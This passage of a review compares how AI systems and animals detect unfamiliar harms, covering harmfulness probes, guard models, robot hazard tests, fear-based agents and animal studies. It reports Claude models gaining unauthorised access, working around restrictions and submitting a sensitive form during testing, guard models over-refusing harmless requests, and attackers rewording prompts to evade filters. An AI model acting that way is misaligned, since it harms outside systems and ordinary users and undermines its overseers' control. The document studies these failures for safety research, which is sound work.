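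*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes, which read a model's internal activations, on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmful and harmless requests share the same alarming words. The probes scored between 0.88 and 0.93 on kinds of request absent from their training, while the best classifier that saw only the text scored 0.73, so the probes were clearly using more than vocabulary on this test. They also worked on *base* models, which developers have not yet trained to follow or refuse instructions, so at least part of what the probes used does not come from safety training.

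The advantage shrank on a second collection, OR-Bench, where the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, but no more than 3% of ordinary instructions. When Tsatsos set the cut-offs to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

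Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, used a harder test made up of 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same subject, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. Probes for five models had separated broad collections of harmful and harmless prompts almost perfectly, but on the pairs their AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their original cut-offs, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones.

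Within a pair, however, the harmful request scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. Both results can be true if a request's subject affects its score more than its harmfulness does. Suppose that a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its harmless partner scores 8, while a harmful request about privacy scores 5 and its partner 4. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any cut-off low enough to catch the harmful privacy request will also block the harmless malware request. Schwarz confirmed that moving the cut-off was not enough, since even cut-offs chosen using other pairs gave an average error rate of 23% to 33%.

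Changing the feature worked better. New probes that Schwarz fitted to labelled pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested, so the activations contained information that the first probes had missed. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that detect deception. When restricted to 8 to 15 selected components of one model's activations, a probe trained on role-playing worked almost as well in new situations as a probe trained on those situations.

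These experiments are evidence that models represent more than the wording of a request. But in both cases, the researchers needed labelled examples of the new problem to find the better feature, and no such examples exist for a harm that nobody anticipated. The experiments also don't show that the models use the better feature when deciding how to respond.

The information does seem to become easier to read as models grow. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six large datasets from pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, for instance, someone asks how to print passable twenty-pound notes, and in its harmless twin they ask about stage money. The researchers measured a probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC. With enough labels, the error followed

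$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model, in billions, and *A* and *α* are constants. On a task about true and false statements, the error fell from 0.18 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. Each doubling in size lowered it by about 14%. The error for general harm followed the same form of law with different constants.

The two examples in each pair share the same sentence form, so these probes could not have succeeded by recognising form. However, the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so the results show how well probes can learn a distinction from many examples, but not how well they handle a new kind of harm.

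### Why probes miss the better feature

Ordinary methods of fitting a probe favour features that vary a lot. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain that these methods penalise large weights. A feature that varies widely needs only a small weight to separate the training examples, so relying on it is cheap. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the activations along direction *k*, and $u_k$ measures how much the probe relies on that direction once differences in variance have been removed, the total penalty is proportional to

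$$\sum_k \frac{u_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

The penalty for relying on a direction with a variance of 16 is therefore one-sixteenth of the penalty for relying equally on a direction with a variance of 1. If sentence form varies more than harmfulness in a model's activations, a probe will tend to rely on sentence form even when harmfulness is the better predictor.

*Whitening* removes this preference by rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance. Holstege and colleagues tested it in a simulation in which a misleading feature matched the correct label in 90% of training examples but only half of the test examples. Whitening made the probes almost perfect when there were fewer irrelevant features than training examples, and it still helped considerably when there were more. It also made probes more reliable on standard tests for misleading cues. But it works only if some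 training examples break the misleading pattern. If every harmful training prompt begins with "How to" and no harmless one does, rescaling cannot show which feature matters.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) changed what the model was doing when they read its activations. They added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, then applied the probe at the end of that instruction. They tested the probe on 13 benchmarks, including ordinary conversations and several kinds of attack on AI systems, each time training it only on the others.

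The instruction improved AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, and the average gain for each model was at most about 4 percentage points. Asking the model to classify the message as "A" or "B" worked about as well as asking whether it was malicious or benign, so the improvement came mostly from asking for a classification rather than from naming the danger. Naming the danger did help the probes catch more attacks when the researchers allowed very few false alarms.

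In Gemma 4, the instruction seemed to make the directions for different sources of attacks more similar. Probes tested on a source they had not been trained on improved from 0.74 to 0.93. In Llama and Qwen, such probes already scored 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction. This is good evidence that malicious prompts from different sources have something in common inside these models.

The feature they share is less certain. David and Fomin explicitly do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness, and they point out that their added instruction is itself a pattern of wording. Several of the benchmarks contain attempts to manipulate a model, so the shared feature could just as well be manipulation as harm to anyone.

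### Probes in production

Google DeepMind has deployed probes to detect cyberattack requests to its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how a probe can fail even if it detects the right feature. They trained probes mostly on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens that contained a harmful request among large amounts of harmless code. A simple probe that averaged its score over all the tokens missed 99% of these attacks.

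Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens can hide a harmful request in a long prompt. If the 20 tokens of a harmful request each score 10 and all other tokens score 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 200 tokens but 0.0002 in a prompt of a million tokens.

Using the highest running average of the scores, instead of one average over the whole prompt, reduced the share of missed attacks from 99% to 1.7%, so the scores for individual tokens must have contained a useful signal. But a long prompt offers many chances for harmless text to score highly by accident, and false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.6%. The selected probe weights some tokens more than others, averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

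No design was best on every test, and the researchers concluded that good coverage also requires varied training data. The probe they selected still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose. They did better by combining a probe with a language model that judged only the cases where the probe was uncertain. This combination made fewer errors than the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

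When choosing the cut-off, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as much weight as the rate of missed attacks. This looks like the reverse of the smoke detector principle, but it depends on how rare attacks are. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, there are 9,999 opportunities for a false alarm for every opportunity to miss an attack. A weighting of ten to one then implies that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm:

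$$\frac{9{,}999}{10} \approx 1{,}000$$

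## Tests of AI agents and filters on unfamiliar hazards

A probe can find a harmfulness signal in a model's activations without showing whether the model's behaviour depends on that signal. This is easier to study in robots, because an experimenter can measure whether a robot arm moves towards a danger or away from it.

### Robots that see an accident

Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, tested three *vision-language-action models*, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The tests used 1,200 computer-generated videos from the RoboShackles collection and 306 from HomeSafe-Bench. In each video a robot causes harm in a home, for example by starting a kitchen fire or stabbing a person. The models received one frame at a time, always with the instruction "complete the household task".

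To find out whether the harm registered inside the models, the researchers measured how much the activations changed between frames about a tenth of a second apart. They compared these changes with the ones in *calm* frames, from before any harm was visible. Apart from a small correction, their score is

$$Q = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\delta_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the rate at which activation *j* changes, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the average and standard deviation of that rate in calm frames. A change therefore counts for more in an activation that is normally steady. If the standard deviation is 1 for one activation and 5 for another, a rate 5 above average adds 25 to the sum for the first and 1 for the second.

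In all three models, the score rose as the harm approached and peaked when it became visible. The effect was clearest in the parts that process images and language, and weaker in the part that generates movements. But accidents also involve a lot of motion, spilling and flashing. When Vo and Phung compared frames with similar amounts of visual change, the difference near the harm shrank to about a third of its original size. Much of the response was therefore to visual change. GR00T N1.7 was a partial exception, because its language activations stayed unusual after the harm even compared with frames matched for visual change, time into the video and type of danger.

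The score also measures only how unusual a change is. A cat jumping onto the table might get the same score as a knife wound, so a harmless surprise would be a useful control.

For the second test, the researchers rebuilt the positions of the robot's gripper and the danger in a simulator, and recorded the first movement that each model produced. They measured its direction as

$$R = \frac{\text{distance to danger before} - \text{distance to danger after}}{\text{distance moved}}$$

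A gripper that moves 5 cm and ends up 4 cm closer to the danger scores 0.8. Vo and Phung counted scores above 0.5 as movement straight at the danger and scores below −0.5 as movement away. If the arm moved in random directions and the danger was not too close, about a quarter of its movements would count as straight at the danger, a quarter as away, and half as sideways.

Most first movements went towards the danger for all three models on RoboShackles and for two on HomeSafe-Bench. There, the third model, X-VLA, moved towards the danger, away from it and sideways about equally often. These results come from the 981 scenes in which the researchers could locate the gripper and the danger without guessing, fewer than half of the scenes they had reconstructed.

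The models clearly lacked a general reflex to withdraw, but it is less clear that they ignored the danger. Vo and Phung did not measure movements from calm frames, so they cannot tell whether the harm changed what the arm did. An arm that reaches down towards the table in every scene would appear to approach any danger on it. Their only instruction told the models to finish a task and did not mention safety. Approaching is also sometimes right, for instance to move a cloth away from a flame.

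### Agents trained with a version of fear

Other researchers have tried to build caution into agents through *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and learns from numerical rewards and penalties which ones earn the most. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared such an agent with animals. Eight thirsty mice crossed an arena with obstacles to reach water while a robot chased them and blasted them with air if it got close. The agent navigated a simulation of the same arena, gaining 1 point for reaching the goal and losing 1 for a blast.

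The mice reached the goal without being caught in 86% of runs and the agent in about 80%. The mice kept to the walls, paused at the entrance and peeked out from behind obstacles when they could not see the robot, while the agent took a direct route and never waited. The mice avoided the robot after one blast, but the agent needed several to learn to avoid it.

The agent was reckless partly because of how it was scored. A blast took away no more points than the water added, and waiting only delayed the reward. Under the smoke detector principle, a small loss justifies little caution. The blasts did the mice no lasting harm either, so their caution probably comes from the danger that capture posed to their ancestors.

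Han and colleagues made two changes. First, they multiplied the penalties by 200 when the agent replayed its past experiences during training. This made it try more varied routes and follow the walls more, but it still did not wait. Second, they lowered the value of situations in which the choice of action matters a great deal. An agent of this kind estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. The researchers trained it towards the target

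$$r + \gamma\left[\,Q(s', a') - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_a\,Q(s', a)\right]$$

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, *a*′ is the action the agent would take there, *γ* makes later rewards count for less, and *α* sets the strength of the new penalty. The variance is large when some actions would turn out well and others badly.

Suppose three actions are worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in a sheltered spot, and −0.9, 0 and 0.9 near the robot. An ordinary agent chooses to be near the robot, because the best action there is worth more. The variances are about 0.007 in the shelter and 0.54 near the robot, so with *α* = 1 the modified agent values the shelter at 0.69 and the spot near the robot at 0.36, and chooses the shelter.

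| | Mice | Original agent | Agent with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with waiting near the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average length of a run, in steps | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |

The match is impressive, but Han and colleagues designed the changes to reproduce behaviour they had seen in the mice, and the agent's behaviour was sensitive to the strength of the penalty. The overlap measures only whether mice and agents visited the same places, not how often. The agent also still learned about this one predator by being caught.

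The researchers also let ChatGPT-4, a language model now several generations old, control the simulated mouse in a few trials. Its output described the plan as "moving cautiously towards the goal", but it entered the arena much as the original agent had. It did move away from the robot once the robot came into view. A model's description of its plan as cautious is therefore weak evidence that it will act that way.

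An agent cannot learn from a mistake that kills it. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, address this by giving the agent a fear response in advance. Their agent explored a simulated sidewalk where certain moves ended the episode without a penalty. The researchers trained a network with a memory to distinguish 38 three-step sequences that approached this fatal outcome from 38 that did not. As the agent moved, the network compared its last three views with the stored examples. The agent received a penalty if those views resembled the fatal sequences closely enough to pass a threshold.

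| Fear signal | Average steps survived (maximum 150) | Average reward for the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0 |
| Based on a single view | 61 | 0.000 |
| Three views, low threshold | 129 | 0.001 |
| Three views, middle threshold | 135 | 0.000 |
| Three views, high threshold | 108 | 0.001 |

The agent survived somewhat longer with a low or middle threshold, so it can learn to avoid a fatal outcome from examples alone. But it almost never completed the task, whereas a method that started from a known good solution scored 0.769 on it. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the agent's failure partly to a learning algorithm that explores poorly.

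The fear signal based on a single view backfired. It penalised the agent by about half a point at every step, so the quickest way to end the penalty was to end the episode. A fear signal needs to stop when the agent moves to safety, or it gives the agent no reason to go there. Even the successful versions, which had no experience of dying, learned from examples of the danger they would later face, so the kind of danger was already familiar to them.

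*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) illustrates how a learned fear can persist after it stops being useful. A simulated agent searches a ten-by-ten grid for food, some of it poisonous. It can see the whole map but can't tell which food is safe. Eating poisonous food leaves a negative memory that raises the path cost of nearby cells, and the agent's planner chooses the route with the lowest total cost.

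Suppose that a corridor leads to food in 6 steps and a detour takes 14. If bad memories add a penalty of 10 to the corridor, its total is 16 and the planner takes the detour. It keeps doing so until the penalty fades below 8 because, like a person who avoids every dog, it never gets the chance to learn that the danger has passed. Howard calls this a phobia and presents it as an illustration from one simple kind of simulation, so it shows that such avoidance can arise but not how often.

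### Guard models and new kinds of threat

Developers often add a *guard model*, a separate model that screens requests, replies or planned actions, rather than change how cautious the system itself is. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested how well guard models handle unfamiliar material. Their benchmark, GuardZoo, combines 32,460 conversations from nine earlier collections and sorts the unsafe ones into 15 categories. They trained guard models on seven of the collections and kept the other two for testing.

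The measure in this table, *F*₁, combines the share of unsafe conversations that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Guard model | Collections used in training | Held-out collections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 91.4 | 46.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 90.9 | 65.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| RouteGuard 8B | 91.5 | 66.3 |

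Five models that score almost the same on familiar collections differ by nearly 30 points on held-out ones. Part of the drop in *F*₁ would occur even if a detector worked equally well on both, because *F*₁ falls when unsafe cases are rarer. Judging from the reported scores, more than half of the familiar conversations were unsafe, compared with less than a quarter of the held-out ones. This cannot explain the differences between the models. Plain accuracy hides the problem because a model that labelled every held-out conversation safe would have scored at least 76%, while Qwen3Guard 8B scored about 81%.

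The held-out conversations came from new sources but were not chosen to contain new kinds of harm. To test new kinds of harm, Mo and colleagues added five broad domains of threat one after another, including cyberattacks and violations by AI agents. When they retrained a single guard model on each new domain, it got worse at identifying the categories overall.

Their alternative, RouteGuard, consists of small expert models for separate domains and a router that selects which experts examine a conversation. To add a domain, the researchers trained a new expert, left the existing ones unchanged and updated the router with a fifth of the data from all domains. This preserved performance better.

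The new expert still needs labelled examples of the new threat, so RouteGuard makes a threat easier to learn once somebody has identified it. How well it handles a threat the first time depends on how far the existing experts and router generalize. On the held-out collections, the version in the table was only slightly better than Llama Guard 3 at detecting that something was unsafe, but it had a clearer advantage in naming the category.

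### Physical hazards and false alarms

In a home, the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on what is nearby. Watering a plant is harmless unless, for example, there is a power strip underneath it. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether guard models recognize such combinations. The model receives a photograph and a planned action and has to decide whether the action would be risky. In some of the 329 cases, the hazard is present but the action does not affect it, for example because the power strip is away from the plant. Other cases keep the action but remove the hazard. A model that reacts to every power strip, or to every mention of water, will therefore misjudge some of these cases.

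The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right in 58.4% of cases. On a smaller sample, people scored 85.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 55.5%, so the photographs evidently contained enough information. Choi and colleagues also trained two small guard models on 15,100 computer-generated examples. These came close to the larger models on the full test but scored 50.5%, about the same as guessing, on the sample that people judged. Newer models have replaced both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so the scores may understate what current systems can do.

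The errors were mostly false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 83.3% of the harmless cases as risky. This is the physical counterpart of *over-refusal*, in which a chatbot turns down harmless requests. The test had roughly equal numbers of risky and harmless cases, so the model's 58.4% accuracy implies that it also flagged nearly all of the risky ones.

A high rate of false alarms can be reasonable. In a simulated household, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88% of the risky steps, and 22% of its alarms were correct, which is about 3.5 false alarms for each real one. The smoke detector principle can easily justify that ratio. If each stop causes one unit of loss, the alarms are worthwhile as long as each accident they prevent would have caused more than about 4.5 units.

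More seriously, the alarms carry little information. In the photograph test, the model flagged about 100% of risky cases and 83% of harmless ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.2. If one action in 100 is risky, an alarm raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 1.2%. A robot that obeyed these alarms would stop even for most harmless actions, and its owner would probably switch them off.

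The models also over-reported fires, electrical faults, slips and cuts, and under-reported crushing, contamination and chemical exposure. Choi and colleagues think the models respond to what looks dangerous without working out what the action would cause. The models that planned the robot's actions chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time when a guard correctly identified both the hazard and the type of risk, but only 28.4% of the time when it got both wrong.

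### Filters with two stages

Running a guard model on every request is slow and expensive. Developers can reduce the cost by screening requests with a cheap filter and sending only some to a slower one. Google DeepMind's combination of a probe and a language model works this way.

Suppose the fast filter uses 1 unit of compute per request, the slow one uses 100, and the fast one sends 2% of requests to the slow one. The average is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units per request, compared with 100 for the slow filter alone. But the slow filter never checks the requests that the fast one lets through. If the fast filter catches 95% of harmful requests and the slow one catches 95% of those it receives, together they catch about 90%. For an unfamiliar harm, the fast filter could catch a much smaller share, and improving the slow filter would not catch the requests that the fast one missed.

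RouteGuard's router also lets clearly safe conversations skip the experts. But in its larger versions the router has 4 or 8 billion parameters and each expert only 0.6 billion, so the first stage takes more compute than running a single expert.

After its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched its records in two stages. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts in the second stage. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

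The first stage checked for a connection to the outside world, not for harm. A model needs that connection to do any kind of harm to anyone's systems over the internet. Like looming, it is a simple cue that many different dangers share. An earlier, narrower search showed how such a filter can fail, because it missed a set of transcripts with internet access that included one of the four incidents.

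### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic described another group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During testing and internal use, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the earlier incidents.

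Some of these cases look more like failures to avoid a hazard than failures to recognise it, because a model that works around a restriction has usually detected the restriction. But the model may not have recognised that getting past it could harm someone. For example, it might treat a blocked page as a technical fault, which would be a failure of recognition.

Submitting a form is just as ambiguous, because the model may not have recognised that real people would read it. In the four earlier incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A system that relied on those instructions could recognise harm in general and still miss it here, because damage to a simulated company harms no one.

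Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents the company had reported by the end of August to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness is a failure of avoidance. Motivated reasoning is harder to classify, because a model that argues itself into thinking an action is acceptable may have recognised the harm at first and lost sight of it later.

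Transcripts alone may not show whether a model failed to recognize a harm or recognized it and failed to avoid it, since ChatGPT-4's description of its own caution did not match its movements in the arena. Researchers could instead measure the model's internal activity along a harmfulness direction just before it acted. A strong signal would suggest that the model recognized the harm but did not avoid it, and a weak signal would suggest that it did not recognize the harm, provided that the probe works in situations unlike those used to fit it. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would also need to know how often Claude met similar restrictions and stopped, since the collected cases are all failures.

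Some of Anthropic's remedies work whichever explanation is right. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a news agency report, says that Anthropic has restricted some types of internet access during testing. Anthropic has also deployed a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

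## Where the comparison with animals holds and where it fails

The most obvious objection to comparing AI systems with animals is that a mouse running from a looming disc protects only itself, whereas Anthropic's classifier protects other people's computers by blocking a model's actions. The objection is weakened by evidence that some animals also avoid harming others, and will give up food to spare a companion pain.

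### Animals that avoid hurting a companion

In 1964 the psychiatrist Jules Masserman and his colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to pull two chains for food, one of which delivered twice as much as the other. They then made the chain that delivered more food also shock a second monkey in plain view. Ten of the 15 monkeys switched to the other chain, which halved their food. Of the remaining five, one pulled neither chain for five days and another for 12.

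Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, used more controls. A rat could press either of two levers for a sucrose pellet, and the researchers noted which one it preferred. For the next three days, pressing that lever also gave a one-second shock to a cage-mate behind a perforated, transparent divider. The rats at the levers had each received four shocks beforehand, so they knew what a shock felt like.

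The table shows how many rats moved away from their preferred lever by more than chance would explain.

| What happened | Rats tested | Rats that switched |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred lever shocked a cage-mate | 24 | 9 |
| Neither lever shocked anyone | 14 | 1 |
| Shocks came at times unrelated to the lever | 8 | 0 |
| The victim was a stranger | 12 | 2 |
| The rat had never been shocked itself | 14 | 2 |
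| The shock lever gave two pellets, the other one | 7 | 3 |
| The shock lever gave three pellets, the other one | 11 | 0 |

In the third row, the most informative control, the victims received as many shocks and showed as much distress, but the rats at the levers did not change their choice. A neighbour's suffering therefore made rats switch levers only when pressing the lever caused it.

The effect was also limited. Some rats gave up one pellet out of two to spare a neighbour, but none gave up two out of three. Fifteen of the 24 rats in the main group did not switch levers significantly, although they switched as readily as the others when the researchers later offered extra food for switching. A separate group of 21 rats, which had practised for about 480 more trials, showed no significant switching.

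According to *Exploring rodent prosociality*, Hess and colleagues later repeated the task with a harder choice, in which a rat that avoided shocking its neighbour got no food. Female rats delivered more shocks than males, a difference not seen in the 2020 experiment.

### Selfish reasons for sparing others

These results do not show that rats care about their neighbours. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues point out that the victim's reactions may simply be unpleasant to the other rat, or may make it afraid for its own safety. Rats will also change levers to avoid a loud noise or a bright light. The earlier paper *Response suppression to a distressed conspecific* raised the question of whether a rat responds to another's distress any differently than to inanimate stimuli.

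One way to test whether an animal helps another to relieve its own distress is to give it a different means of escape. *Why help others?* describes an experiment in which rats could free a trapped cage-mate, and some could also retreat to a dark room. The rats that could retreat took longer to open the trap, which suggests that the rats were partly trying to relieve their own distress. The same review reports that rats learned to press a bar to help a squealing, suspended rat, but also to switch off a recording of squeals.

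Strong distress can prevent helping. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* cites an experiment in which a rat struggled visibly in a cylinder too small to turn around in. The other rats avoided the cylinder and never pressed the lever.

Rats also give more weight to their own pain. In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, sounds signaled to a rat whether pressing a lever would lead to a shock and which rat would receive it. The rats pressed less often when the other rat would be shocked than when there would be no shock, and significantly less often still when they would be shocked themselves.

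In *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, Keysers and Gazzola (2023) argue that rats and mice become afraid when others are afraid mainly because this alerts them to danger. A rat may freeze when it hears another rat move about and then fall silent. If it has somewhere to hide, it hides, which doesn't help its frightened companion. Many animals also flee at the alarm calls of other species, whose welfare they have no obvious reason to protect.

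On this account, a companion's fear is an abstract feature because it can signal any danger the companion has noticed, including one the observer has never met and cannot see. Sensitivity to others' distress may therefore have evolved partly as another way to detect threats to oneself.

Keysers and Gazzola note that an animal's motive for not harming a companion makes little difference to evolution, because the companion benefits either way. The motive matters more for AI, because it determines what happens when the victim is out of sight. A rat that only wants the squealing to stop has no reason to spare a neighbour it can't hear, and a language model that writes a scam email never hears from the person who loses money. If animals avoid hurting others only because distress is unpleasant to witness, they are a poor model for a system that has to protect distant strangers.

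### When the act itself becomes unpleasant

People, at least, can learn to avoid harmful acts even when they don't see the victim suffer. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed a *violence inhibition mechanism*, which makes a person stop when they see someone's sadness or fear, much as a submissive posture can end a fight between animals. After an act has repeatedly led to distress, the thought of the act becomes unpleasant too. In *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality*, Blair, Marsh and colleagues (2006) attribute this learning to the amygdala and argue that this learning is impaired in people with psychopathy, who reason normally in general but have marked difficulty with moral questions about harm.

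In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested whether an act can be unpleasant when everyone knows it is harmless. They recruited 108 people and asked one group to perform five pretend attacks, such as firing a disabled handgun in a researcher's face and smacking a lifelike doll against a table. A second group watched someone else perform them, and a third performed similar but innocent actions, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with a rubber knife.

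The researchers measured how much the participants' blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress. They calculated the resistance to blood flow as

$$\text{resistance} = 80 \times \frac{\text{average arterial pressure}}{\text{blood pumped by the heart per minute}}$$

While they waited, this figure rose by an average of 75 in people about to perform an attack, 34 in those about to watch one and 29 in those about to do something innocent. If the stress came only from imagining the victim's pain, watching should have been as stressful as acting. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people also have an aversion to the act itself.

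The evidence has weaknesses. The researchers had to exclude 33 people from the physiological analysis, and participants who attacked reported feeling no worse than those who watched. Attacking a stranger in a laboratory may also be more embarrassing than slicing cardboard, which could explain some of the difference.

If the conclusion is right, this aversion is another response to a simple cue. It occurs when an act looks and feels violent, even if the act hurts nobody. Cushman and colleagues warn that it may therefore fail for acts that do not look violent, such as signing a torture order or pressing a button that releases a bomb. A language model's actions almost never look violent either.

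### Cues in the world and cues in text

Looming is a reliable cue because an object's image on the retina grows as it approaches, but harmful text has no feature that identifies it as reliably. The same instructions for testing a lock can come from a locksmith or a burglar, and the same description of a poison can appear in a murder plan or a safety leaflet.

Suppose that 100 people send a model the same request for help breaking into a computer network, and 99 of them have permission to test the network. A filter that reads only the request must treat all 100 alike, however well it understands the words. Each sender has a 1% chance of being an attacker, and the filter can improve on that estimate only with other information, such as who the sender is or what they asked for earlier.

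Intent also affects how people judge harm. The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected to Blair's theory by pointing out that an earthquake causes great distress but nobody thinks it morally wrong. Blair and colleagues reply that an act is wrong, rather than merely bad, when someone intends the harm or could expect it. But harm can also affect how people judge intent. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe that they discuss, a company chairman starts a programme purely for profit and says he does not care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 85% of people said he harmed it intentionally. When the programme helped, only 23% said he helped intentionally. A filter that learned to recognise intent from human labels could pick up the same asymmetry.

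Cruder mistakes are common too. In 2026 the trade publication it-daily reported, in *False Positives*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was blocking programmers' requests, or passing them to an older model, if the programmers' files contained words such as "security", "unsafe" or "hook", which are all ordinary technical terms in programming. The reported behaviour resembles the song sparrow's alarm calls at a teddy bear, because in both cases something harmless shares a feature with a threat.

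The best reply to this objection is that some abstract features of harm can be put into words. Blair and colleagues describe a study in which Judith Smetana used nonsense words to tell children about acts. When the children heard that "X has done dool and made Y cry", they treated dool as a moral offence, like hitting. When they heard that X had done dool and the teacher had told him off, they treated it as a breach of convention, like talking in class. They didn't know what dool was, so they must have relied on its consequences.

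The children in Smetana's study came closer than the animals in any of the experiments to recognising an unfamiliar harm by what it does to someone. A language model could in principle do the same. The "afraid" vector grew more active as a dose of Tylenol became dangerous, which suggests that models can respond to unstated consequences. But Smetana told the children that the victim, Y, cried. People who ask a model for help with something harmful rarely mention the victim, so the model has to work out the consequences itself.

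### What "never seen" means for a language model

A mouse can respond to its first hawk because mice that ignored hawks left fewer descendants. Such selection is slow and preserves only the response, not the reason it worked. It can't prepare an animal for dangers that did not threaten its ancestors.

Language models learn from written descriptions, which cover a much broader range of harms than those that shaped animals' innate fears. They include harms to strangers, near misses, and harms that occur only in novels, and they explain how each one came about. A model can therefore learn about carbon monoxide or pension fraud without anyone having to die in the process, although it can also learn things that are false.

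A harm can be new to a language model in several senses. It may be absent from the examples used to teach the model what to refuse, but well described elsewhere in its training text. It may be a new combination of familiar elements, such as an old scam that uses a new payment system. Or nobody may ever have written about anything like it. Only the last case resembles a lizard's first encounter with a cat on an island that had no predatory mammals before. That case is also the hardest to test, because researchers who can describe the harm can usually find something similar in the training text.

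A deprivation experiment would require training a large model on text with every mention of a particular harm removed. That would be expensive, and related descriptions would probably remain. Testing a model on an invented hazard would be cheaper. A researcher could describe two fictional substances, state in separate places that one releases a gas and that the gas reacts with the other substance, and then ask the model to plan a task that brings them together. A model that flagged the danger could not have memorised it, though it would still be relying on training text about real chemicals.

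The comparison works better with animals that learn from one another. Cook and Mineka's monkeys came to fear toy snakes by watching films, without being hurt themselves. The children in Blair's theory learn from other people's distress. In both cases someone else's experience replaces the learner's own, as it does when a model learns from text.

But the monkeys and children already find it unpleasant to see a frightened or crying companion, and they come to fear or dislike whatever accompanies it. In Byrnes's theory, the steering subsystem produces the initial reaction. A language model learns to predict descriptions of suffering much as it learns to predict descriptions of furniture, and its developers later add most of its tendency to avoid harm. This may partly explain why a model can know a great deal about a harm and still help to cause it.

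### Opponents that learn within hours

Some threats change in response to the defence. The stripes that hide a cuttlefish's approach from crabs are an example, but they presumably took many generations to evolve. A person trying to get around a model's safeguards can read the refusal, reword the request and try again within a minute. Someone who finds wording that works can publish it the same day.

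The number of attempts is important even if each is unlikely to succeed. If a filter stops a fraction 1 − *q* of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If attempts were independent, a filter that stops 99% of them would let at least one through 63% of the time when someone tries 100 times, and more than 99% of the time when they try 500 times. Real attempts are not independent, because near-copies of a failed prompt will probably fail too, and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. A hawk rarely gets 100 attempts at the same mouse, and each failed attack uses energy and alerts the prey.

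Developers therefore measure both how often a filter works and how much effort it takes to defeat it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters that protect models against prompts written to evade safeguards, reports the number of serious vulnerabilities that testers found per thousand attempts. This rate is more informative than the total because some groups of testers make far more attempts than others. Five vulnerabilities in 10,000 attempts is a rate of 0.5 per thousand, while five in 500,000 is 0.01.

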